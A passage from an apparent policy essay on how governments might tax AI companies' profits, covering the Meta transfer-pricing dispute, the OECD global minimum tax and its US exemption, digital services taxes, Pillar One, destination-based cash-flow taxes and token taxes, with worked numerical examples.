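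Meta's dispute has gone further in court and tests the American method of correcting a price that turns out to be too low. In 2010, Meta, then called Facebook, entered a cost-sharing arrangement in which an Irish subsidiary paid for technology, marketing assets and rights connected with the user community, according to Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court*. The IRS valued what the subsidiary received at 19.9 billion dollars. In May 2025, after years of litigation, the US Tax Court accepted the IRS's method but rejected several of its assumptions and reduced the value to 7.8 billion, as Weaver explains in *A Tale of Two Wins*.

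The IRS then turned to a rule on "periodic adjustments", which lets it revise the price later based on what the subsidiary actually earned. Broadly, it can do so if the subsidiary's profits exceed one and a half times its investment, both measured in present value. In the example of the licensed model, fees worth 6.14 billion dollars would allow an adjustment if the subsidiary had paid less than 4.10 billion. A company that stayed just above that price would save only about 10 per cent of its tax, compared with 44 per cent at a price of 2 billion. If courts uphold the rule, it will be a strong safeguard against underpriced AI models, because the IRS won't have to prove what anyone expected at the time of the sale.

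Meta is challenging $15.95 billion in tax and penalties (TaxProf Blog, *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court*, 2025). The IRS argues that the 2025 judgment on the original price does not prevent later adjustments based on actual transactions (Moses, *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling*, 2026). In June 2026, Meta replied that the IRS wanted a "do-over" for 2017–2019, valuing the same assets again by another method (Moses, *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*, 2026).

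Meta's objection has some merit, because a company that pays a fair price for a risky asset should be able to keep the gain if the asset does well. Companies rarely tell the IRS that their subsidiaries paid too much. But without a rule of this kind, the tax office has to rely on the company's own forecasts. In both disputes, the government is still arguing over profits from seven or more years ago. Interest can compensate for the delay, but the government cannot plan a yearly basic income around money that may arrive a decade late or not at all.

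### Where the rights are now

Companies rarely disclose which subsidiary owns which intellectual property, but several large companies have moved rights back to the United States. Google stopped licensing its technology through Bermuda, Facebook moved rights home from Ireland, and Microsoft moved some back from Puerto Rico. In their latest annual figures, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each booked at least 90 per cent of their profit in the United States, while Microsoft booked 62 per cent there. Microsoft still sells to much of the world through Ireland. Apple remains one of Ireland's largest taxpayers.

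Moving profit from Ireland to the United States is good for American tax revenue but does little for France or Germany. A French customer's payment for an AI service may now add to profit in California instead of Dublin, but France doesn't tax the profit in either place.

The rights moved back to the United States when American tax rates were low. Since the 2017 law, the United States has also taxed companies' income from foreign customers at a reduced rate, now about 14 per cent, below Ireland's 15 per cent for large companies. A much higher American tax on AI profits would give companies more reason to hold the rights abroad.

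In the licensed-model example, if the foreign tax were 15 per cent instead of 5, selling the rights for 2 billion dollars would no longer save tax at an American rate of 21 per cent. The group would owe 1.34 billion with the sale and 1.29 billion without it. At an American rate of 50 per cent, it would owe 1.92 billion with the sale and 3.07 billion without it, so the underpriced sale would save 1.15 billion unless Congress also raised its tax on the foreign subsidiary's earnings.

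## The 15 per cent global minimum tax

A government that raises its tax on AI profits loses less to profit shifting if low-tax countries raise their rates as well. To bring this about, more than 135 countries and territories agreed in October 2021 on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals, under rules known as Pillar Two. The first countries applied the minimum in 2024, and since January 2026 groups with an American parent have been exempt from parts of it. The next section covers Pillar One, the other half of the agreement, which concerns the countries where customers live.

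### How the top-up works

The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021) sets out the rules. They cover groups that operate in more than one country and had revenue of at least 750 million euros in two of the previous four years. The European Union's version, *Council Directive (EU) 2022/2523* (2022), also covers large groups that operate only at home.

For each country, a group adds up the profits of all its subsidiaries there and the taxes on those profits:

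effective rate = taxes ÷ profit

top-up = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − exclusion)

From 2033, the exclusion will be 5 per cent of the group's payroll in that country plus 5 per cent of the value of its buildings, machines and other tangible assets there. Until then the percentages are higher, and in 2026 they are 9.4 per cent of payroll and 7.4 per cent of assets.

The minimum tax is based on the profit in a company's financial accounts, with some adjustments, not the profit on its tax return. Tax that the company has postponed by expensing its servers counts as paid, though at no more than 15 per cent, so expensing does not by itself lead to a top-up.

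Suppose a group has a subsidiary in a country where it pays 5 per cent tax. In the first column the subsidiary owns the rights to an AI model and little else, and in the second it runs a data centre. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| | Licence company | Data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | 100 | 100 |
| Tax already due | 5 | 5 |
| Payroll | 2 | 5 |
| Tangible assets | 2 | 1,000 |
| Exclusion, at 5% of each | 0.2 | 50.25 |
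| Profit subject to top-up | 99.8 | 49.75 |
| Top-up at 10% | 9.98 | 4.98 |
| All tax, as a share of profit | 15.0% | 10.0% |

At the 2026 percentages, the data centre's total is only 7.6 per cent, while the licence company's stays at 15.

The difference is justified because the top-up falls mainly on rent. If investors require 8 per cent on the billion euros, 80 million of the data centre's profit is the normal return, and the exclusion currently covers 74 million. But the minimum tax is weakest where the machines are, which is a drawback for a government hoping to tax automated production. The exclusion is based on the servers' depreciated value, so a company keeps it only by continuing to buy new ones.

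Because the rules pool a group's subsidiaries within each country, they can encourage it to build servers where it books its licence fees. Profit shifting, which used to move profits only on paper, would then move some real investment too. If the data centre earned only 20 million euros, about 30 million of its exclusion would go unused. If the licence company were in the same country, the group could set the unused part against the licence profit and save 3 million in top-up tax.

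### Who collects it

The country where the subsidiary is based has the first claim to the missing 9.98 million, which it can collect from the licence company through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can charge the parent. If that country has no such rule either, other countries where the group operates can collect the money, usually by refusing deductions to the group's local subsidiaries. They divide it according to how many of the group's employees and how much of its tangible property each country has.

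This order changes the incentives of a low-tax country. Before the minimum, a country that raised its rate from 5 to 15 per cent risked losing the licence company to a rival. Once the group owes 15 per cent wherever it books the profit, staying at 5 per cent no longer attracts companies and gives 10 million euros to another government. Adopting the rules is voluntary, but a country that stays out loses revenue to those that adopt them.

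Companies still save tax by shifting profit, though less than before. The structure described earlier costs 6 million a year and moves 100 million of profit out of a country taxing at 25 per cent. A 15 per cent minimum cuts the saving from 20 million to 10 million, which is still more than the structure costs. For a company in a country taxing at 20 per cent, the saving falls from 15 million to 5 million, which is less than the cost. A higher tax on AI profits there would make the structure worthwhile again.

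### The exemption for American groups

The United States helped negotiate the agreement but never adopted the rules, and it withdrew its support in January 2025. A temporary provision protected profits inside the United States from other countries' top-up taxes, but only for financial years starting before the end of 2025. On 5 January 2026, the 147 countries and territories now in the negotiations agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement, set out in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026).

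Under the deal, a group can opt out of top-up taxes charged by its parent's country and by third countries if the parent's country has three things: a corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent, a minimum tax of at least 15 per cent on profits reported in the accounts, and a broad tax on foreign profits. When the deal came out, only the United States qualified, according to the accounting network RSM. Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028.

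American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that levy them. Ireland is one, so the exemption does not lower the tax Apple and Microsoft owe on profits they book there. Amgen, GE Aerospace and Mastercard were among the American companies that paid top-ups for 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026), and the exemption is not retroactive.

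It does matter in countries without a domestic top-up. There, an American group faces only the American tax on foreign profits, which is 12.6 per cent minus a credit for 90 per cent of the foreign tax. That tax pools profits from different countries. Suppose a group earns 100 million dollars in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent and another 100 million in Germany, which taxes it at 30 per cent. The American tax before credits is 25.2 million, the credits are worth 31.5 million, and the group owes nothing more. It pays 5 per cent on its profit in the low-tax country, while a German or Japanese competitor would pay about 15 per cent.

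A low-tax country would charge American groups a top-up that nobody else can collect mainly because its tax must apply to all groups alike. If it spared the Americans, other countries would stop recognising its top-up tax and could collect from the remaining groups themselves. Guidance from September 2026, listed in the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*, closes a related gap by not counting "explicitly conditional taxes", broadly those that a company owes only if another country's minimum tax would otherwise apply. This incentive to tax all groups should hold in countries with a mixture of multinationals, but a country that hosts almost only American ones has much less to lose by sparing them.

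The exemption also covers profit earned inside the United States, where the big technology companies book most of theirs. Microsoft's federal rate there was 2.4 per cent. It rises to about 11 per cent after adding the tax Microsoft postponed by deducting equipment early, counted at the 15 per cent the rules allow. That figure excludes state taxes and other postponed tax. Without the exemption, foreign governments might have had a claim on part of the gap between that rate and the 15 per cent minimum. The American system still qualified for the exemption because the test covers all large American groups together over several years.

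Alex Cobham of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance, said OECD members had given up their "sovereign right to tax businesses operating within their own borders", as RegFollower reports. This overstates the loss. A country can still tax the profit an American group books there, including through a top-up, but it has lost a claim on profit booked elsewhere. By contrast, Michel (2026), who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that the revenue foreign governments expected from American groups "was never really theirs". That is reasonable for profit from American data centres, but much weaker for profit that a group earned from French customers and moved to a low-tax island.

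In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief for a reform group, Milin and Georges still prefer the compromise to abandoning the minimum tax. That seems right, because the compromise keeps the domestic top-up taxes, which account for most of the minimum tax's effect.

### Who has adopted it and what it raises

More than 60 countries and territories apply the rules, Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026. They include Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and most of the European Union. By May 2026, 50 domestic top-up taxes and 44 taxes on parent companies had passed the OECD's initial checks, according to RegFollower. The Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman were the latest to qualify with domestic taxes.

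The OECD has repeatedly lowered its estimates of how much revenue the minimum tax will raise. In 2023 it expected the tax to add 9 per cent to worldwide corporate tax revenue. The table shows its later estimates.

| Estimate | Billions of dollars a year | Share of worldwide corporate tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast of January 2024 | 155–192 | 6.5–8.1% |
| Forecast of July 2026, with the American exemption | 91–155 | 3.2–5.4% |
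| Estimate for 2024, the first year | 90–124 | 2.4–3.4% |

The January 2024 forecast comes from *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024), and the newer one comes from an OECD presentation summarised in EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). The exemption explains only part of the fall, because the OECD also changed its data and model. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) uses a separate model and estimates a net worldwide gain of 136 billion dollars.

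The figure for 2024 is an estimate, not a count of money received. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper, compares groups with revenue just above 750 million euros with groups just below. After the minimum took effect, the effective tax rate of the larger groups rose by 1 to 2 percentage points relative to the smaller ones, and the paper calculates the revenue from that difference. The comparison isolates the tax's effect well for companies near the threshold. It is much less certain that the result applies to Apple or Microsoft, which are hundreds of times larger and organise their taxes differently.

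Companies filed their first returns under the rules in 2026, so actual receipts are only starting to appear. Ireland expects its top-up tax to raise 5 billion euros in 2027 and 3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

Gidron and colleagues estimated that governments lost 267 billion dollars to profit shifting in 2023, so the first-year estimate equals between a third and a half of the loss. But top-up tax collected by Ireland or Bermuda doesn't compensate Germany or France, which gain mainly if companies stop moving profit out. For Slovakia, *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (2025) estimates from tax records that top-up taxes will supply 45 per cent of the extra revenue, or 53 million euros, and that the rest would come from ordinary corporate tax.

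### What the low-tax countries did next

The OECD (2026) expects the minimum tax to raise effective rates in investment hubs by 5.5 to 6.9 percentage points and reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 per cent. These are model estimates, and nobody has yet measured how much less profit companies shift.

Early reports suggest that companies are staying where they are and paying the tax. Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax (Speck 2026, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*). Jersey and Bermuda also expect large windfalls. This fits the first section's point that the tax base responds less when many countries raise their rates together. But Guernsey's figure comes from a politician with an interest in the policy's success, and companies may be waiting for the rules to settle.

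Low-tax countries have kept their low rates for companies below the threshold and have also turned to subsidies. In *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) find that these countries now compete through tax incentives and special regimes designed to fit the rules. They conclude that the minimum will probably change tax competition without ending it.

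The January 2026 package made this easier. A tax credit normally lowers a group's effective rate and so leads to a top-up. But credits tied to spending or to the production of goods can now count as tax paid, up to 5.5 per cent of payroll or of yearly depreciation, whichever is greater.

Suppose the example data centre makes a profit of 100 million euros and faces an ordinary tax of 15 million, and its servers and buildings lose 200 million of value a year. The government can give it a credit of up to 11 million for buying servers. The company then pays 4 million in tax, but the rules treat it as having paid 15 million. For the licence company, the credit is limited to about 0.1 million, because it has hardly any employees or machines.

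The limit answers part of the objection that credits have replaced low rates. A country has to attract real machines or jobs to offer credits within it, so it cannot give a 4 per cent rate to a company that brings only a contract. This is less helpful to a government that wants to tax automated production, because countries then compete for data centres instead of paper profits, as American states have come to do.

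Some avoidance may also shift to low-tax places within countries. *The Effect of Global Anti-Tax Avoidance Efforts on Sub-National Profit Shifting* (2026) finds that multinationals more affected by international rules against tax avoidance expanded in such places, where profit tax revenue rose strongly. The paper covers these rules in general, not only the minimum tax.

### Complexity and investment

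Michel complains more broadly that the tax costs too much for what it raises, with compliance costs alone probably in the billions. The rules are complex enough that, for the first filings, the OECD had to publish workarounds and tell tax offices to switch off some automatic checks on returns. From 2027, and in some cases 2026, companies in countries with clearly adequate tax can use a simpler calculation based on figures they already prepare for their accounts. Even if compliance cost companies 5 billion dollars a year, an illustrative figure, that would be about 5 per cent of the lowest revenue estimate.

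The OECD's first-year study found no significant fall in investment or employment. Michel rightly calls this finding premature, since companies plan data centres years ahead. But Michel's suggested figure of 8 per cent less investment from a 1.7-percentage-point rise in effective rates looks far too high. In the model of the 2017 American tax law, a 14-point rate cut raised domestic capital by only about 3.5 per cent. The minimum tax also largely exempts the normal return on machines, at least until the exclusion shrinks.

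Michel's best argument is that countries could have taxed their own multinationals' foreign profits without a worldwide agreement, as the United States did. The study found that effective rates rose most for groups whose parent company's country applies the minimum to them. But a country that acts alone gives its companies a reason to move their headquarters abroad. Under the worldwide agreement, other countries can tax profit left untaxed, which makes such a move less useful unless the company moves to the United States.

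### Raising the minimum for the most profitable companies

The Windfall Trust proposes gradually raising the minimum for the largest and most profitable companies, perhaps to 25 per cent, while countries set their own rates for all others. It suggests this would raise "a minimum of $400 billion" a year in extra revenue, which it calls a ballpark figure. The Trust starts from the OECD's old forecast of up to about $190 billion at 15 per cent and reasons that a higher minimum would apply to much more profit. In support, it cites an EU Tax Observatory estimate that moving from 15 to 21 per cent would roughly double the European Union's revenue from the minimum, from about 80 to nearly 170 billion euros.

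World Commerce Review's *Low-taxed profit of MNEs* allows a rough check. Large multinationals earned 5,929 billion dollars a year on average in 2017–2020 and paid 19.1 per cent of it in tax. Raising that average to 25 per cent would bring in 350 billion. A 25 per cent minimum would raise more, because companies already paying above that rate would continue to do so. The 272 billion dollars of profit taxed above 35 per cent bore at least 27 billion more tax than it would have at 25 per cent, so the minimum would raise at least 377 billion.

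So 400 billion is the right order of magnitude for all large multinationals, especially as profits have grown since 2020. But that calculation includes what the 15 per cent minimum already raises, and it leaves out the exclusion, the American exemption and any response by companies. The Trust also proposes the higher rate only for the most profitable firms, while its estimate appears to include all companies above the 750-million-euro threshold. Extra revenue from the policy as described would probably be well below 400 billion at today's profits.

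Even the full amount would come to about 49 dollars a year per person worldwide. If the United States received all of it, the money would cover 13 per cent of Nayebi's basic income. The Trust is planning for a future in which AI companies earn far more than they do now, and the revenue would grow with their profits.

The Trust would set the rate by the size of a company's profit, which is a poor measure of rent. A company earning 100 billion dollars on 2 trillion of capital makes a return of 5 per cent, less than investors usually require, yet it would fall in the top bracket. A company earning 1 billion on 2 billion of capital makes 50 per cent and could fall below the threshold. A threshold based on the return on capital would come closer to the Trust's aim of taxing rent. The Trust also expects companies to split up to stay below the threshold. Creating subsidiaries wouldn't help, because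 the rules add up profits across the whole group, but separating into independent companies could.

Enforcing a 25 per cent minimum would require new laws in dozens of countries. South Africa's statute, for instance, automatically adopts later changes to the OECD's rules, except changes to the minimum rate (see the definition of "GloBE Model Rules" on acts.co.za). In the European Union, all 27 governments would have to agree.

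The hardest part would be the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. A 25 per cent minimum would be higher than its federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent. If the exemption stayed, a European AI developer would owe at least 25 per cent on most of its profits worldwide, while an American rival could owe much less. That would give the European company a strong reason to move its headquarters to the United States. Low-tax countries that host mainly American groups would also have little reason to go above 15 per cent.

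The Windfall Trust accepts that the proposal is unrealistic for now, but argues that a severe economic shock from AI could change what governments will agree to. Governments have already promised to review the American exemption by 2029, looking for companies that move their headquarters and for profits that build up in countries without a top-up tax. The agreement commits them to act on any substantial risk they find, but does not specify how.

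## Taxing AI revenue where the customers are

The minimum tax raises little revenue for a country that buys its AI from abroad. Suppose a British law firm pays an American developer 10 million pounds a year to use a model. The firm deducts the payment from its taxable profit, and the developer books its own profit in California or Dublin. Britain could tax the payment. It already taxes the revenue that search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and the United States has threatened tariffs of 100 per cent in response to such taxes.

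### What a country that imports AI can reach

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, by Leonard Wossnig of University College London, compares the taxes open to such a country. In its simulated economy, robots do routine work and AI does skilled work. Competition pushes the profit on robots down to an ordinary return, but the AI's foreign owner earns rent by charging a licence fee on top of the cost of computing. Wossnig sets the fee at a quarter of the value added in the half of the economy that uses AI, which comes to 13.1 per cent of national output.

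The table shows what each tax does once the economy has settled.

| Tax | Yearly revenue, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary corporate tax only | about 0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on local AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

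A withholding tax is a tax the customer deducts from a payment before sending it abroad. Even the amount in the last row would cover less than half of a basic income costing 11 per cent of GDP.

Several of these results follow from the assumptions. The corporate tax collects almost nothing because the model assumes that the licence fee is deductible and that competition removes all other profit. Moving the servers abroad does not reduce the levy's revenue because the levy is defined by where the customers are. Wossnig also concludes that token and compute taxes largely miss the rent, but the model contains no tokens, so this conclusion rests on argument rather than simulation.

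The foreign share of capital depends on what the AI owner does with its fees. In the main version, the owner can only spend them on assets in the country, and it ends up with most of those assets. If it instead takes all the fees home as goods, it ends up owning nothing there, but the country's output is about 30 per cent lower.

The size of the rent is the most important assumption, because the leading developers still lose money. When Wossnig varies the fee from 10 to 40 per cent of value added, the revenue changes but the ranking of the taxes stays the same.

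The levy also falls less on rent than the comparison suggests. At a rate of 10 per cent, it raises 3.7 per cent of output only if its base is 37 per cent of output, nearly three times the rent. About two thirds of its revenue therefore comes from the ordinary income of AI computing. Only the withholding tax falls entirely on rent, but Britain could not charge it on American companies today because its tax treaty with the United States sets the rate on royalties at zero.

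In a further experiment, the owner books part of the rent through a low-tax country, where neither the levy nor the withholding tax reaches it. With a full set of taxes in place, this cuts revenue from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. Owners could realistically respond to a withholding tax on licence fees this way, but a levy on sales to local customers should be harder to escape, because the customer stays in the country whichever subsidiary sends the bill.

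### Two per cent of revenue

Britain's experience suggests that a tax on revenue from local users is hard to avoid. Since April 2020 it has charged a digital services tax of 2 per cent on the revenue that search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax applies to groups with more than 500 million pounds of such revenue worldwide and more than 25 million in Britain. According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), the tax office has found no avoidance or fraud connected with the tax. A company cannot lower its bill by inflating its costs, because the tax is charged on revenue. But companies also have little to gain from avoiding a 2 per cent tax, so the record is only weak evidence that a 10 per cent levy would see as little avoidance.

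The drawback is that the tax does not depend on how profitable a company is. France has taxed revenue from targeted advertising and online marketplaces at 3 per cent since 2019, so the table shows both rates.

| Profit as a share of revenue | 2% of revenue, as a share of profit | 3% of revenue, as a share of profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 40% | 60% |
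| Loss | Still due | Still due |

A company with 100 million pounds of revenue and a 10 per cent margin makes a profit of 10 million. At the British rate of 2 per cent of revenue, it owes 2 million, a fifth of its profit. Under the basic rule, it would owe the same amount if it made a loss. Britain allows an alternative calculation for services with a margin below 2.5 per cent, which reduces the bill to zero for a service that loses money. Companies can also usually deduct the tax from their profit for British corporation tax, though this saves little for a company that has already moved its profit elsewhere.

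A revenue tax would therefore be heaviest on young AI developers with thin margins or losses and lightest on the established companies they compete with. It would also raise money in years when those developers owe no profit tax. A government that needs to support displaced workers early may value that, but it would be taxing companies that have not yet earned any rent.

### Who pays it

The British tax raised 380 million pounds in 2021–22, almost 40 per cent more than officials had first forecast. It raised 944 million in 2025–26 (Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes*, 2026), and the official forecast for 2030–31 is 1.4 billion (Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031*, 2025). The French tax raised roughly 750 million euros in 2024.

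The British receipts are about 14 pounds a year per resident, or 0.03 per cent of GDP. That is less than a hundredth of what the levy in Wossnig's simulation collects, because the simulated levy has a rate five times as high and a base more than twenty times as large relative to the economy.

Customers pay some of the tax. Amazon raised its fees for British marketplace sellers by 2 per cent and for French ones by 3 per cent, and Google added 2 per cent to the bill for advertisements shown in Britain. The UK government acknowledges that some companies have passed on part of the cost. Before the French tax began, the accounting firm Deloitte forecast in a study for a technology trade group that consumers would bear 55 per cent of it, businesses that use the platforms 40 per cent and the large digital companies 5 per cent.

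That forecast is probably too favourable to the industry's case. Google sells advertisements by auction, so an advertiser who expects a 2 per cent surcharge can bid less, which leaves Google bearing some of the tax. Theory also suggests that a dominant company passes on only part of a revenue tax. For example, a company might charge 100 pounds for a service that costs it 40 to provide. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, its most profitable response to a 2 per cent tax is to raise the price by about 41 pence, so customers pay around a fifth of the tax. If the service cost nothing to provide, the company would not raise the price at all, because the price that maximised revenue before the tax would still do so after it.

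Answering a question with an AI model uses chips and electricity, so customers would probably bear more of a revenue tax on AI than of one on ordinary software. In a competitive market, they would bear nearly all of it. The tax would fall on the owners of AI mainly where they have market power.

### The American response

Digital services taxes fall mostly on American companies, and US administrations of both parties have treated them as discriminatory. Between 2019 and 2021, US trade officials investigated the taxes of several countries, including Britain and France, and prepared tariffs of 25 per cent, which they suspended while countries negotiated. On 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 per cent tax. Canada withdrew the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. Its parliamentary budget office had forecast that the tax would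 raise 7.2 billion Canadian dollars over five years.

India has also dropped its version and Italy has agreed to reform its own, according to Wossnig, while France has been warned of retaliation over a proposed increase. The South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026) reports that Trump made the threat in June 2026 against countries with digital services taxes. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes the target more narrowly, as European Union countries planning new ones.

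Britain has wavered over its digital services tax. In August its government signalled that it might reconsider the tax after American officials said their tariff threat was "not a bluff" (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). In September Tax Justice UK urged the government to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies (*Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax*, 2026). In October Armstrong reported a claim that ministers had abandoned a separate warehouse tax for fear of American retaliation (2026, *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’*). Talks on the digital tax were still stalled at the end of that month, according to Kirkwood (2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*).

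The tax currently raises too little to justify a trade war. British companies sell roughly 60 billion pounds of goods a year to the United States, more than sixty times what the tax raises. Wossnig argues that the case for accepting retaliation strengthens as automation proceeds, because a country that gives in loses more. A levy of 3.7 per cent of British GDP would raise about 110 billion pounds a year, more than the value of those exports. But the American government would also have far more reason to fight a tax of that size, and it could restrict access to chips and AI models as well as tax goods. The model leaves out retaliation, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

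### Pillar One's formula

Governments designed Pillar One, the other half of the 2021 agreement on multinationals, to replace digital services taxes with a share of actual profit. It would cover groups with more than 20 billion euros of revenue and a profit margin above 10 per cent. The formula treats profit above 10 per cent of revenue as residual profit and gives a quarter of it to the countries where the customers are, in proportion to sales:

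profit a country may tax = 25% × (worldwide profit − 10% of worldwide revenue) × (local sales ÷ worldwide sales)

Suppose an AI company has revenue of 100 billion pounds, profit of 30 billion and 5 per cent of its sales in Britain. Its residual profit, the part above 10 per cent of revenue, is 20 billion. Pillar One would let the countries where its customers are tax a quarter of that, or 5 billion. Britain's share would be 250 million, which would raise 62.5 million pounds at its 25 per cent corporate rate. A 2 per cent digital tax on the company's 5 billion of British sales would raise 100 million. Pillar One would raise more than the digital tax only from companies with margins above 42 per cent, and it would raise nothing from developers that lose money.

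Its main advantage is that the calculation starts from the whole group's worldwide profit, so a company cannot reduce the amount by charging its subsidiaries more. Other countries would also have to give relief for the tax, so the same profit would not be taxed twice.

Like the Windfall Trust's profit threshold, however, a margin above 10 per cent is a crude test for rent, because it ignores how much capital a company uses. If the company in the example needed 400 billion pounds of servers and buildings and investors required an 8 per cent return, the normal return would be 32 billion pounds, more than its entire profit of 30 billion.

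The OECD estimated that the formula would reallocate about 200 billion dollars of profit a year and raise worldwide tax revenue by 17 to 32 billion. Negotiators published a draft treaty in 2023. It can take effect only if countries that are home to at least 60 per cent of the affected companies ratify it, so in practice the United States must be one of them. The UK government notes that countries have not reached a final agreement, and it still promises to abolish its own tax if they do.

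### The destination-based cash-flow tax

A country could make transfer prices irrelevant, without waiting for a treaty, by adopting a destination-based cash-flow tax. A company would pay tax on its sales to customers in the country, minus its wages and purchases there. It would deduct the cost of machines in the year it buys them. It could not deduct imports, and it would owe no tax on exports.

To see what happens to transfer prices, take an AI company's British subsidiary with sales S, local wages W and a licence fee p that it pays to an Irish affiliate. With ordinary profit taxes of 25 per cent in Britain and 15 per cent in Ireland, the group owes

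0.25(S − W − p) + 0.15p = 0.25(S − W) − 0.10p

Each extra pound of licence fee saves it 10 pence. If both countries adopt the cash-flow tax, the fee is a non-deductible import in Britain and an untaxed export in Ireland. The group then owes

0.25(S − W)

and p has disappeared. With sales of 100 million pounds and wages of 10 million, raising the fee from 80 to 90 million cuts an ordinary British tax bill from 2.5 million to zero. Under the cash-flow tax, the bill is 22.5 million whatever the fee.

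If only Britain adopts the tax, the group owes 0.25(S − W) + 0.15p and wants the lowest possible fee. Profit then moves out of Ireland's accounts. This reverses ordinary tax competition by giving Ireland a reason to adopt the tax too.

The tax is less effective at capturing rent that foreigners own. Suppose an American developer sells 100 million pounds of AI services in Britain when a pound is worth 1.20 dollars, so it receives 120 million dollars. If it has no local costs, a 25% tax leaves it with 75 million pounds. But a tax on all imports that exempts all exports should push the pound up, in theory by a third, to 1.60 dollars. The developer's 75 million pounds would then be worth 120 million dollars, the same as before the tax. The loss falls mainly on British residents who own companies or foreign assets, because their profits bear the tax and their foreign savings buy less at home.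 A digital services tax is too narrow to move the currency like this, so more of it can fall on the foreign owner.

Nobody knows how far or how fast currencies would adjust. In 2016, House Republicans proposed a 20 per cent tax of this kind for the United States. Retailers who sold imported goods doubted that the dollar would rise enough to protect them, and party leaders dropped the plan in 2017. The tax also exempts exports, which is a difficulty for the country where AI companies are based. A developer that sold mainly to foreigners would deduct its American wages and data centres, owe nothing on most of its revenue, and could receive refunds year after year.

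### A United Nations treaty

Most bilateral tax treaties stop a country from taxing a foreign company's business profit unless the company has a physical presence there. Facebook, for example, has some 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there, according to Human Rights Watch. Dozens of governments are negotiating a United Nations tax treaty that could change this rule, and they could adopt it in 2027. African countries have proposed letting governments also tax a company where its customers make payments or take part in its market. This would cover digital subscriptions and could include AI services.

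The United States has withdrawn from the talks. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so the old rule would still protect American companies in any country that has a bilateral treaty with the United States, unless the two countries renegotiated that treaty. The new treaty would mostly help member governments tax multinationals from other member countries, where few leading AI developers are based.

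Kenya's experience suggests that a country can have the right to tax foreign companies and still collect little. It has no tax treaty with the United States and introduced a 1.5 per cent digital services tax on foreign providers in 2021. In 2024 the tax raised 5 million dollars. Kenya then switched to a levy that assumes a profit margin of 10 per cent and taxes that profit at 30 per cent, equivalent to 3 per cent of revenue. Human Rights Watch reports that the two taxes together raised 12 million dollars in one fiscal year, a small amount even for Kenya. A tax office has few ways to collect from a company with no staff or property in the country, so the parts of the UN treaty on cooperation between tax authorities could matter as much as the new taxing rights.

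### Taxing tokens

American proposals more often tax tokens, the units in which developers measure use. The investor Mark Cuban has suggested that the federal government charge AI providers for every token. Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, included a token tax in a plan to support workers. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, would add a 10 per cent tax to what customers pay for tokens. Amodei has mentioned a 3 per cent levy on revenue from models.

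A fixed charge per token is the weakest of these designs. The commentator Dave Friedman, whose objections Wossnig summarises, estimates that token prices fall roughly two-hundredfold a year. A charge of 1 dollar per million tokens is 10 per cent of a 10-dollar price, but twenty times the price if it falls to 5 cents. Providers also decide how to divide text into tokens. One that split a document into 900 tokens instead of 1,300 would cut its tax by 31 per cent without doing any less work. The versions that Weinberg and Amodei suggested avoid both problems because they are percentages of what customers pay.

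Friedman also objects that a tax on American providers would favour foreign ones. Wossnig accepts this objection for the United States, where the providers are based, but not for a country that imports AI and taxes all sales to its residents. The United States could also tax sales to its residents, provided it could collect from foreign sellers. Neither tax would apply to a company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own servers, since it buys no AI service. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) add that taxes on the electricity or water that AI uses could lead companies to move the computing abroad.

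Korinek and Lockwood would charge token and digital services taxes only to final consumers and exempt purchases by businesses. If business purchases were taxed too, the tax would build up along the supply chain. Suppose a developer sells 100 dollars of model use to a software company, which uses it to build a tool that sells for 150. A 10 per cent tax on both sales collects 25 dollars, or 17 per cent of the final price, while a company that did everything itself would owe only 15. Companies could therefore cut their tax by merging. Korinek and Lockwood object more strongly to taxes on computing power or on owning robots, because these raise the cost of investment directly.

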